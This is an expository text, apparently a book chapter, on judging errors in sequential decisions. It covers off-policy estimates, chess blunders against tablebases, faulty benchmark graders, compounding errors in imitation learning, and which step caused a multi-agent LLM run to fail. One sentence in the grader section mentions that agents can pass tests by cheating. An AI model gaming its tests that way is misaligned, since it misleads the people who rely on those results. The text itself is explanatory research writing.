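A single correct label lets us score every output a classifier could have given. If the correct label for a mushroom is "death cap", we know that "chanterelle" would have been wrong. But after an action, we see only the result of that action. If a robot grips a parcel from above and drops it, we don't learn whether gripping it from the side would have worked.

Shperberg and colleagues conclude from this that working out whether an action was suboptimal is, in general, the same task as learning an optimal policy. Even after an obvious disaster, it may be unclear which action caused it. They describe a chain of states in which both available actions lead to the next state, all the way to a crash. Once the agent enters the chain, it can't avoid the crash, so the mistake was whichever action led into the chain, not the last action before the crash. Their method avoids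 the problem by assuming that the agent is told when an action is catastrophic. They suggest that this information could come from running a simulator backward from the crash, or from an investigation by experts, as happens after aviation accidents.

Missing results also affect learning. In the type of training that Miłosz and colleagues use, an update gives credit only to moves the network tries. If an early misjudgement reduces a move's probability to zero, that move's result never appears again, so no later update can correct the error.

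If the agent picked its actions partly at random and someone recorded the probabilities, we can estimate how a different policy would have done. The inverse-propensity estimator weights each recorded reward by how much more likely the new policy $\pi$ was to take that action than the old policy $\mu$:

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i$$

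Suppose a warehouse robot has handled 100 light parcels and 100 heavy ones. It gripped light parcels from the side 10% of the time and heavy ones 90% of the time. The reward is 1 if the robot holds on to the parcel and 0 if it drops it. We want to know how well a policy of always gripping from the side would do.

| Parcels | Chance of a side grip | Side grips tried | Successes | Weight of each | Weighted successes |
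|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 light | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 heavy | 0.9 | 90 | 45 | 1.11 | 50 |

Side grips succeeded in 55 of 100 attempts, but this understates their success rate across all parcels, because 90 of those attempts were on heavy parcels, which are harder to hold. The estimator counts each of the ten light parcels as ten, which gives (100 + 50) / 200, or 75%. It gives grips from above a weight of 0 because the new policy would never use them.

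The large weights also make the estimate depend heavily on a few records. If one of the ten light parcels had slipped, the estimate would have fallen by 5 percentage points. If the robot had never gripped a light parcel from the side, the records would contain nothing to weight. The ratios multiply over the steps of a run, so a ratio of 2 at each of 20 steps gives a weight of about a million. Practitioners often cap the weights for this reason, which makes estimates steadier but biased. Miłosz and colleagues, who generate practice games with a sharpened version of their network's policy, cap each weight at 1.

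### Blunders with exact answers

Chess is a rare case where the results of other moves need not be missing, because anyone can set up the position again and try them. The rules involve no chance, so perfect play by both sides from a given position always leads to the same win, draw or loss, which is called the position's minimax value. Nobody can compute this value for most positions, but for those with only a few pieces, programs have worked backward from positions where the game is over and stored every value in an endgame tablebase.

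Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase for up to six pieces to judge human moves. They defined a blunder as a move that worsens the minimax value for the player who makes it. They searched about 200 million amateur games and a million tournament games for positions with six pieces or fewer, leaving out those where the player was already lost, because no move there can be a blunder. That left 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 by the strongest players in the world.

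If a win is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, a blunder is a move with an action gap of ½ or 1. Anderson and colleagues count both sizes equally, so their blunder rate measures how often errors occur rather than regret. It handles ties properly because every move that keeps the position's value counts as correct. In the most common positions, either exactly one move is a blunder or all but one are.

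They call the share of legal moves that are blunders the position's blunder potential, $\beta$. It is the error rate of a player who moves at random. Real players do better, and a simple rule fits them fairly well. If a player is $c$ times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, then

$$\text{blunder rate} = \frac{\beta}{c - (c-1)\beta}$$

The best-fitting $c$ was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. By this rule, an amateur blunders about 6% of the time when half the moves are blunders and about 38% of the time when nine in ten are. A tournament player blunders about 1% and 8% of the time in those two cases.

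In amateur chess, the position predicts blunders better than the player's skill or remaining time does. Anderson and colleagues built a set of amateur decisions, half of them blunders, and trained a model to predict which were blunders. Features of the position alone gave 75% accuracy, compared with 55% for the players' ratings alone, 53% for the time left on the clock, and 50% for guessing. Weak players with a few seconds left blundered less often in positions where 40% of the legal moves were blunders than strong players with most of a minute left did where 80% were. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. An error rate for actions therefore means little without a description of the states in which the agent acted.

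Anderson and colleagues considered using a chess engine as the judge, which would have let them cover the whole game, but objected that an engine's ratings come with no guarantee. An engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result, which makes it hard to call the lower-rated move an error. The tablebase verdict is also limited, because it assumes a perfect opponent. Two moves may both lead to a draw with best play, while one of them creates positions that a human opponent will often misplay. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the less challenging move could count as a milder kind of blunder, but they keep to the strict definition.

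### A classifier that plays chess

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) turned chess into a classification problem by using an engine to judge moves. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, with 50 milliseconds per move. This produced about 15 billion estimates. They divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained a network to predict the bin for a given position and move. The network rates every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected value.

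Ruoss and colleagues spread each label over nearby bins, so that the loss penalizes a model less for predicting a neighbouring bin than for predicting one at the far end of the scale. A plain classification loss would penalize both errors equally.

They scored the networks in four ways. Move agreement is how often a network picks the same move as Stockfish. A ranking score compares the network's order of all the legal moves with Stockfish's. Puzzle accuracy is how often the network plays the entire solution of a chess puzzle. Playing strength is an Elo rating, calculated from game results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 0.91 points per game, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw.

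The scores can lead to quite different conclusions. For one comparison, Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on the same million games with different targets. One learned to predict the value of each move, another the value of each position, and another the move Stockfish rated highest.

| What the network learned | Move agreement | Puzzles solved | Elo relative to the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
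| Value of each move | 63.0% | 83.3% | +492 |
| Value of each position | 58.5% | 77.5% | +257 |
| Stockfish's best move | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0 |

The last two networks differ by less than 2 percentage points in agreement, but the stronger one's lead of 257 Elo points would give it about four fifths of the points in a match. The network in the first row had about 30 times as many training examples, because each position has many legal moves. With equal numbers of examples, the two value-trained networks were about equally strong, and the best-move network was still about 250 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that it learned less because its labels contained less information. A best-move label records which action has a gap of zero and discards the size of every other gap. When moves tied for best, the label was an arbitrary choice among them.

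The largest network in "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search", with 270 million weights, solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. In fast games on Lichess, it earned a rating of 2895 against people but 2299 against other programs. The paper gives several possible reasons for the difference. People tend to resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable because they rarely play each other, and programs may punish the occasional tactical mistake more severely. Chess masters who looked at the games found that most losses to programs came down to a single blunder, which resembles a policy that takes the best action 95% of the time and the worst one 5% of the time. In one game against a person, the network gave up a piece in a way that Stockfish judged unsound, but the opponent made a mistake six moves later and lost. The sacrifice was an error against a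 perfect opponent, but moves like it may partly explain the network's high rating against people.

When it was winning, the network could switch from one winning plan to another, move after move, and end up with a draw. Moves that lead to certain victory all fall in the same top bin, so the learned values don't favor a quick win over a slow one, and each of these moves had a gap of zero. A discount factor below 1 would have broken the tie by giving the faster win a higher value. Ruoss and colleagues instead let Stockfish pick the move when the top five moves all look winning and Stockfish agrees, so the ratings include a little help from Stockfish.

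The network also receives only the current board, while the rules allow a draw if the same position occurs three times. A move can be the best one given the board and still turn a win into a draw because of the game's history. Such a move is wrong given the facts, but not given the information the network had, and Ruoss and colleagues had to add a separate check for it.

### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

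Later networks play better. Monroe and colleagues used almost the same tests and reported that their best network without search had a rating of 2466 and solved 97.2% of puzzles, compared with 2299 and 94.2% for the 270-million-weight network. A faster version solved slightly fewer puzzles than the 270-million-weight network (93.5%) but had a higher rating (2374). These ratings depend on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the same 270-million-weight network at 2505 and the 136-million-weight version at 2584, which reverses the order that Ruoss and colleagues found. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for any of these networks because none has played at classical time limits. Engines that search remain well ahead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero in April 2026, though on a different scale.

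A chess network's accuracy in choosing moves and its playing strength usually rise together. Ruoss and colleagues found that puzzle accuracy tracked overall strength, and *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports a network that beat a best-move predictor by 653 Elo points and by 19 percentage points in move agreement. But one measure can rise while the other falls. As a control experiment, Miłosz and colleagues took the faster network of Monroe and colleagues and trained it further on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.85% to 96.80%, the largest gain in their study, but its rating fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against the version without the extra training, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

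A puzzle is a position chosen because it contains a winning move. Most positions in a game contain none, and the puzzle-trained network probably became worse at those. In the example with three actions, by contrast, both policies faced the same state. But in both cases, the count of correct answers leaves out most of what determines the return. It omits the size of the gaps in the example and most of the positions in the experiment.

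### When the grader is wrong

Most agents work on tasks that have no equivalent of a chess tablebase or Stockfish. A grader, which may be a test, a rule, a person or another model, determines whether a run succeeded. The grader's verdict is the counterpart of a label in classification, and it can be wrong in the same way.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent edits the code, and automated tests then check whether the problem is fixed. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. In 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and found the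 same flaw.

As with the images that every classifier failed, the 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. That is still about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 are faulty.

These faults are mostly a matter of ties. A programming problem usually has many correct solutions, and the person who writes the tests has one of them in mind. If a test calls a function by a name that the task description never mentions, it will fail every solution that chose another name. An agent could then pass by luck, or because it had seen the original fix in training. The audit found that leading models had indeed seen some of the problems. (Agents can also pass tests by cheating, which a later section covers.)

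A grader's mistake affects more than a wrong label does, because the grader judges a whole run, which may contain hundreds of actions, rather than a single output. The damage is greater if engineers also use the grader's tests as the reward in training. An agent that finds a correct solution but gets a reward of zero becomes less likely to repeat any of the steps that led to it.

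## Errors in a sequence of actions

Imitation learning treats the choice of actions as classification. An expert performs a task, someone records each situation and the expert's action, and a network learns to predict the action from the situation. When the network learns only from a fixed set of recordings, researchers call the method behavior cloning. The first stage of AlphaGo's training worked this way, and its score of 57.0% is a classification accuracy measured on positions from games between people.

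A score like this doesn't measure the size of each action gap. It also leaves out all situations the expert never got into, even though a learner's own mistakes can lead to them.

### Where one mistake leads

Suppose a network learns to steer a car from recordings of a driver who keeps to the middle of the lane. In the recorded situations, the network picks the wrong action 1% of the time. A drive lasts 100 steps, and a step counts as lost if the car takes a wrong action or is stuck. The number of lost steps depends on what happens after a mistake.

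If the situation after a mistake is as familiar as any other, the network makes on average 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake per drive and loses about one step.

But a mistake may put the car near the edge of the lane, a position that never appears in the recordings. Suppose the network picks the wrong action there 90% of the time, and one right action brings the car back to the middle. Mistakes then come in bursts of about ten, and the car loses about 8 steps per drive.

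In the worst case, the first mistake puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the drive. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give the sum for a learner that never gets back on track. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate and $T$ the number of steps, the first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and it costs that step and all later ones:

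$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)$$

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, a drive loses about 37 steps on average. About 63% of drives end in the ditch, and those lose an average of 59 steps.

All three cars have the same error rate on the recordings, which puts a loose limit on the damage. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates a bound that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. The bound assumes that the penalty for each step is between 0 and 1. We can derive it by imagining that the learner and the expert start in the same situation and have the same luck from then on.

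1. They stay together until the learner first picks a different action.
2. The chance of a disagreement is $\epsilon$ per step on average, so the chance of at least one in $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$.
3. Without a disagreement, the learner's cost equals the expert's. With one, the learner loses at most $T$.

Multiplying the chance by the largest possible loss gives

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

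where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert's.

| Error rate on recordings | Steps | Lost if recovery is immediate | Lost if 90% wrong near the edge | Lost if the car never recovers | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 8.4 | 37.2 | 100 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the length of the drive roughly doubles the loss if the car can recover from its errors, and nearly quadruples it if the car can't.

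Ross and Bagnell also gave an example of a policy whose loss grows with the square of the horizon. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning would learn that task perfectly from a single demonstration. The bound is the most harm a given error rate can cause, and a policy produced by training can do far less.

### Asking the expert again

The car that goes wrong near the edge of the lane has a simple problem. It needs examples of what to do there, and a careful driver never provides any. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", that collects them:

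1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those situations.
4. Add the situations to all the earlier data, with the expert's answers as labels.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation.

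In early rounds, the expert can take control some of the time, because a poor first policy would mostly visit situations that a better one never reaches.

How much this helps depends on whether mistakes are repairable. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a policy's error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations that it reaches itself, Ross and colleagues prove that

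$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Near the edge of the lane, $u$ is 1, because the expert would steer back at once. If DAgger lowers the network's error rate there from 90% to 1%, the loss falls from about 8 steps to 1. In the ditch, the expert can't recover either, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is no better than before.

DAgger comes close to this guarantee after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. The $\epsilon$ in its guarantee is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected. That rate may well be higher than the error rate on the original recordings, because the policy must copy the expert in a wider range of situations. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a racing game, with a human expert, and on *Super Mario Bros.*, with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. It did better than earlier methods on both.

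### How many demonstrations a long task needs

Rajaraman and colleagues asked how well any method could do, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They studied tasks with a finite number $|S|$ of situations and a learner that gets $N$ demonstrations. For every such learner, they prove that there is a task on which its expected loss is at least about

$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}$$

The same limit holds if the learner can query the expert during $N$ runs of its own, so DAgger can't do better either. Any learner will sometimes reach a situation that never came up in training, where it has no information about what the expert would do or where its own actions would lead.

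When the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, plain behavior cloning achieves this rate. So on the hardest tasks, questioning the expert improves the loss by at most a constant factor, and a task twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations for the same loss. It helps to know exactly how each action changes the situation, for example from an accurate simulator. With that knowledge, a method described by Rajaraman and colleagues needs at most about 2.8 times as many demonstrations to keep the same loss when the task doubles in length.

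Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, obtained a much better result by looking at whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose a policy would depart from the expert somewhere in 5% of new runs. The chance that it matches the expert throughout 100 recorded runs is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The length of the runs doesn't appear in this calculation. A policy that reproduces all $n$ recorded runs in full is therefore unlikely to go wrong in more than a small share of new ones, however long they are. If training selects from a set $\Pi$ of possible policies, the expected loss is at most about

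$$\frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the most that a whole run can earn. The logarithm allows for the chance that one of many poor policies matches the recordings by luck.

The older argument, which gives $T^2$, combines two worst cases that can't both happen. For a given number of demonstrations, the per-step error rate is highest when a policy makes all its mistakes in a few runs, going wrong at nearly every step. But for a given error rate, the loss is highest when the mistakes are spread over many runs, with one in each.

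The result of Foster and colleagues holds only under several conditions. Training must use cross-entropy, which adds up over the steps and so scores each run as a whole. The network must be able to represent the expert's policy. The total reward must stay within a fixed range however long the run is. If every step can earn 1, then $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon. The same network must also choose the action at every step. If each step had a separately learned rule, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with $T$ as well, and the loss would grow with the square of the horizon, as in the limit that Rajaraman and colleagues found. An expert who acts partly at random also makes the problem harder, and if there are rewards at every step, growth with the square of the horizon is then unavoidable in general.

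Foster and colleagues checked the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, scaling the reward so that the maximum total didn't increase with the length of the run. As they lengthened the runs, the trained policy's loss stayed flat or fell slightly.

None of this helps a car that already has an error rate of 1%. If its mistakes are spread evenly across drives, 63% of the drives still contain at least one. The result means that longer drives do not necessarily require more extra demonstrations to lower that share.

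### When the actions are numbers

So far, the learner's action has either matched the expert's or not. But a steering angle is a continuous quantity, and under the zero-one loss a network that outputs 3.01 degrees where the expert chose 3 is wrong. Such a network would be wrong at almost every step, so researchers instead measure how far its output is from the expert's.

Small distances can be very harmful even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for some stable systems with a smooth, predictable expert, the learner's error while acting is exponentially larger than its error on the recordings. An error that grows by 5% a step, for example, is about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

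The proof uses two systems that a learner can't distinguish using the recordings. Each system has its own expert, and each expert's policy would destabilise the other system. The learner could keep both systems stable by doing nothing, but then it wouldn't be imitating the expert. If it does imitate the expert, it will amplify small errors in one of the systems.

The result covers any method that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a policy that responds smoothly to the current situation, ignores the past, and has either no randomness or the same amount everywhere. Simchowitz and colleagues built one of these difficult systems and trained several policies on it. Standard behavior cloning drifted badly. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by a more complex random process, did better, and they improved further when they committed to four or eight actions at a time.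 But over a long enough run, doing nothing beat every learned policy, because its errors were larger at first but never grew.

Committing to several actions at a time is called chunking, and it was already common in robotics. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that chunking prevents errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable without any steering. A slightly wrong policy that reacts at every step can feed its own errors back into the system. During a chunk the policy doesn't react, so the error has time to shrink as the stable system settles.

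An unstable system, such as a pole balanced on a cart, needs a different remedy. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for such systems, no method that learns only from ordinary recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in general. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to some of the expert's actions during recording, so that the recordings include small departures from the usual path and the expert's corrections. DAgger also collects corrections, but it has to go back to the expert after every round. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, adding noise during the original recordings is enough.

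### Adding up the gaps

Whatever the type of action, there is an exact formula for how a policy's mistakes add up. It is called the performance difference lemma, and the usual credit goes to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford. Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026), in *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*, state it in terms of the action gap $\Delta$, the return lost by taking one action instead of the best one and acting optimally afterwards:

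$$V^*(s_1) - V^\pi(s_1) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The left side is the policy's regret relative to the best policy, and the right side adds up its action gaps over the situations the policy itself reaches.

To see why the two sides are equal, suppose the policy plays the first $t$ steps and a perfect player then takes over. The loss is zero if the perfect player takes over at the start, and it is the policy's full regret if the perfect player never takes over. Moving the takeover one step later lowers the expected return by the average gap of one more action, so these gaps add up to the regret. Ross and colleagues prove their bound for DAgger in the same way, with the expert as the player who takes over. The probability of a wrong action at each step is $\epsilon$ on average, and a wrong action lowers the expected return by at most $u$.

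For the car that can end up in the ditch, a mistake at step $t$ has a gap of $101 - t$. The car reaches step $t$ undamaged and makes its mistake there with probability $0.01 \times 0.99^{t-1}$. Multiplying each gap by its probability and adding up the products gives 37 again. Once the car is in the ditch, every action has a gap of zero, because no action could help. The whole loss comes from the one action that put the car there, even though an observer who sees the wheels spin for 50 steps might count 50 errors.

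The lemma also shows that adding up the gaps over the expert's situations instead can overestimate or underestimate the loss. For the car that can't recover, this gives 50.5 instead of 37, because the sum counts crashes at step 80 in drives that had already ended in the ditch at step 10. For the car that goes wrong near the edge of the lane, it gives 1 instead of 8.

The number of steps alone is not a good measure of how hard a task is. A controller that acts 20 times a second makes twice as many decisions as one that acts 10 times a second, but each decision lasts half as long, so its gap is smaller too. Blanchet and colleagues use this to prove learning guarantees for certain random systems. These guarantees don't get worse as decisions become more frequent, but they can still get exponentially worse as the physical duration of the task increases.

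### Which step lost the run?

To use the lemma, we need the value of every action, and nobody has those values for an agent that searches the web and writes up what it found. People who debug such agents usually ask the simpler question of where the run went wrong.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this into a measurable problem. They studied systems in which several language-model agents take turns, with one agent browsing the web, for example, and another opening files. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose we replace a mistake at step $t$ with a correct action, keep everything before it, and adjust what comes after. If $\tau^{(t)}$ is the resulting run, the mistake is a decisive error when

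$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0$$

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause of the failure.

Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm designed most of the systems, and runs from those last at most 10 steps. Another 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and the longest has 130 steps. Three experts named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They spent 84 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per run. They marked 15% to 30% of their answers as uncertain and settled those cases by discussion.

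Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to do the same job. With GPT-4o, the best method for finding the agent showed the model the whole record at once, and it was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the step went through the record one step at a time, and it was right only 14.2% of the time. Picking a step at random would have scored about 11.6%. (These figures are averages over the two groups of systems, with and without access to the correct answer to the task.)

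Results have improved a lot since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how wrong information passes from one step to another, picks up to four possible causes of the failure, and asks a model whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply prompts newer models.

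| Method | Agent, hand-designed | Step, hand-designed | Agent, algorithm-designed | Step, algorithm-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time, without the answer (Zhang and colleagues) | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o, tracing errors (Liao and colleagues) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted (Zheng and colleagues) | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
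| Claude Opus 5, prompted (Zheng and colleagues) | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

The highest score on all 184 runs combined comes from *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Its method builds a graph of which steps used the results of which others. With the model GLM-5.2, it finds the exact step in 52.7% of runs and the agent in 72.3%.

The differences between the 2026 methods are less certain than they look. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report for hand-designed systems are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, where one run changes the score by 3.6 points. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a step accuracy of 52.0% for its own method on the algorithm-designed systems, but Liao and colleagues list the same method at 45.6%. At 52.0%, it would beat Liao and colleagues' own method, which scores 50.0%.

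Zheng and colleagues also studied small models that do badly at this task, training a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to recognise the decisive step. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the classifier found the step in 47.6% of algorithm-designed runs, while prompting the same model found it in at most 14.3%. They conclude that the model's activations contain the information but its answers don't reflect it. They may be right, but they trained the classifier on the experts' labels, so part of its success could come from learning which steps experts tend to label as decisive.

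### What counts as correcting a step

A step accuracy of about 50% could mean that the methods are poor, or that the correct answer is often unclear. The definition of a decisive error is imprecise because it depends on how the rest of the run changes after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". This could mean that later steps use the corrected result but keep any unrelated mistakes, or that every later step is correct too. Different steps can count as the decisive error under these two readings.

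In one run that Deng and colleagues describe, the task was to count the films that appear in two rankings. An agent fetched the correct table at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* while comparing the lists, so the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. Correcting step 16 would have led to the correct answer, as would correcting step 19 if the agent had checked the table again before answering. Both steps are therefore decisive, and the rule is to choose the earliest, step 16, as the experts did. This choice seems right because step 19 only repeated the error from step 16.

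Suppose an agent has to add two figures, misreads one at step 5 and the other at step 9, and gives a wrong total at step 12. A narrow repair of either misreading leaves the other figure wrong, so the run still fails. Neither misreading is therefore decisive, although together they caused the wrong total. The only decisive step is step 12, where the agent could have rechecked both figures, so the failure is attributed to a step that only passed on the two errors. With a full repair, correcting step 5 also makes step 9 correct, so the run succeeds and the failure is attributed entirely to step 5.

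An early error that the agent later fixes causes the opposite problem. Suppose an agent opens the wrong file at step 3, notices and opens the right one at step 5, then makes an arithmetic mistake at step 20. A narrow repair of step 3 leaves the arithmetic mistake in place, so the rule correctly selects step 20. A full repair of step 3 also removes the arithmetic mistake, so the rule selects step 3 even though that error did no harm. Wang and colleagues avoid this by excusing any error if a later step brings the run back to a valid state. This is sensible if the detour took few steps. But if the agent had a limit of 30 steps and spent 15 of them in the wrong file, the error it fixed may still be the reason it ran out of steps.

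Chance makes it harder to judge whether an action caused a failure, because the same correction can lead to success in one rerun and failure in the next. A website may be down on one attempt and up on the next, and the agent's own actions may be sampled at random. The success rate after the correction therefore has to be compared with the rate when the agent reruns from the same point with the original action. Suppose the agent succeeds in 60% of reruns with the correction and 50% without it. The original action lowered the chance of success by only 10 percentage points, and the failure was mostly bad luck. Reliably telling 60% from 50% takes roughly 400 reruns of each version.

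As Liao and colleagues note, the Who&When labels rest on experts' judgement about what would have happened. The experts didn't rerun anything. The final check in Liao and colleagues' own method relies on the same kind of judgement, made by a model instead of an expert. Some other methods do repeat the runs, which takes a lot of computation.

### The point of no return

Another rule attributes the failure to the action that made it unavoidable, which avoids the question of how to repair the rest of the run.

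In a task without randomness, this rule always gives exactly one answer if success was possible at the start. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the best achievable return is 1 while success is still possible and 0 afterwards. In a failed run, this return drops from 1 to 0 once, so exactly one action has a gap of 1 and all the others have a gap of 0. Anderson and colleagues define a chess blunder by the same logic, and Shperberg and colleagues likewise blame a crash on the action that entered the chain of states leading to it.

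| Failed run | Earliest decisive step, narrow repair | Earliest decisive step, full repair | Failure unavoidable after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks a film (16), answers wrongly (19) | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Misreads two figures (5 and 9), answers wrongly (12) | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| Opens the wrong file (3), fixes this (5), adds wrongly (20), answers (21) | 20 | 3 | 21 |
| Deletes the only copy of a file it needs (8), gives up (15) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

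One rule places the error at the step where failure becomes unavoidable. This works well for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, sending an email or driving into a ditch. But an agent that reads and calculates can nearly always go back and check its work until it submits an answer. The rule therefore places the error at the final step of almost every failed run, which doesn't help an engineer find what went wrong. In a random environment, failure may not become unavoidable until the run ends.

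The rule assumes a perfect agent from each point on, but the agent under examination isn't perfect. A more practical measure is how much each step lowers that agent's own chance of success. Suppose the film-counting agent would succeed in 80% of reruns from just before step 16, in 10% from just after it, and in none once it has answered. Step 16 then accounts for 70 of the 80 percentage points lost. An early error that the agent usually fixes would cause a small drop followed by a rise. Two separate misreadings could share the blame, whereas neither would be blamed under the rule. This measure uses $Q^\pi$ where the point of no return uses $Q^*$, and its drawback is that it needs many reruns.

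If a failure can reasonably be blamed on several steps, a score that accepts only one of them will understate how good a diagnosis is. A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, partly avoids this problem by planting errors in runs and accepting more than one answer for some of them. On 300 of its runs, Deng and colleagues' method finds an accepted step 80.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% on the original dataset. Unclear labels probably explain some of the difference, though planted errors may also be easier to spot.

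An engineer may not need to know the exact step where a run went wrong. When Zhang and colleagues added up the results over all the Magentic-One runs, even their weak methods attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent, as did the experts. Deng and colleagues tested their diagnoses by giving them to a system that writes advice for an agent based on its past runs. The agent's accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual advice.

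## When a prediction feeds a decision

A person or a program usually acts on a classifier's output. An error in that output does harm only if it changes the action, and many errors don't. Whether an error matters depends on what the decision-maker could lose.

### The threshold for acting

The forager's best action was to discard a mushroom that was probably edible. To find out when the best action changes, let $p$ be the probability that the mushroom is poisonous. Keeping it costs $99p$ on average, and discarding it costs $1-p$. Discarding is better when

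$$1 - p < 99p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 0.01$$

The same algebra works for any choice between acting and not acting. If acting needlessly costs $C_{\text{alarm}}$ and failing to act when needed costs $C_{\text{miss}}$, the best rule is to act whenever the probability exceeds

$$c = \frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is also where the most probable label changes. For the photographed mushroom, with its 10% chance of being poisonous, the best label and the best action differ once a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. For the forager, a miss is 99 times as bad, so he throws away every mushroom whose probability of being poisonous is between 0.01 and 0.5, even though its most probable label is "edible".

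In terms of the network's scores, the forager should keep the mushroom only if the score for "edible" is higher than the other score by at least 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99. The network applies the label "edible" whenever that score is the higher of the two. For the photograph, the difference was 2.2, so the label was "edible" but the forager should not keep the mushroom. Someone cataloguing photographs for a museum could use the same network with a threshold of zero.

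The forager needs accurate probabilities only near the threshold. If the network gives 0.4 when the true probability is 0.1, the forager discards the mushroom either way. If it gives 0.02 when the true probability is 0.005, the forager discards a mushroom worth keeping.

### What a probability score adds up

The developer of a mushroom classifier may not know who will use it or how much harm each kind of error would do them. Developers therefore score the predicted probabilities directly, often with cross-entropy, also called log loss, or with the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each of these scores is a sum of losses from many decisions, even though its formula doesn't refer to any decision.

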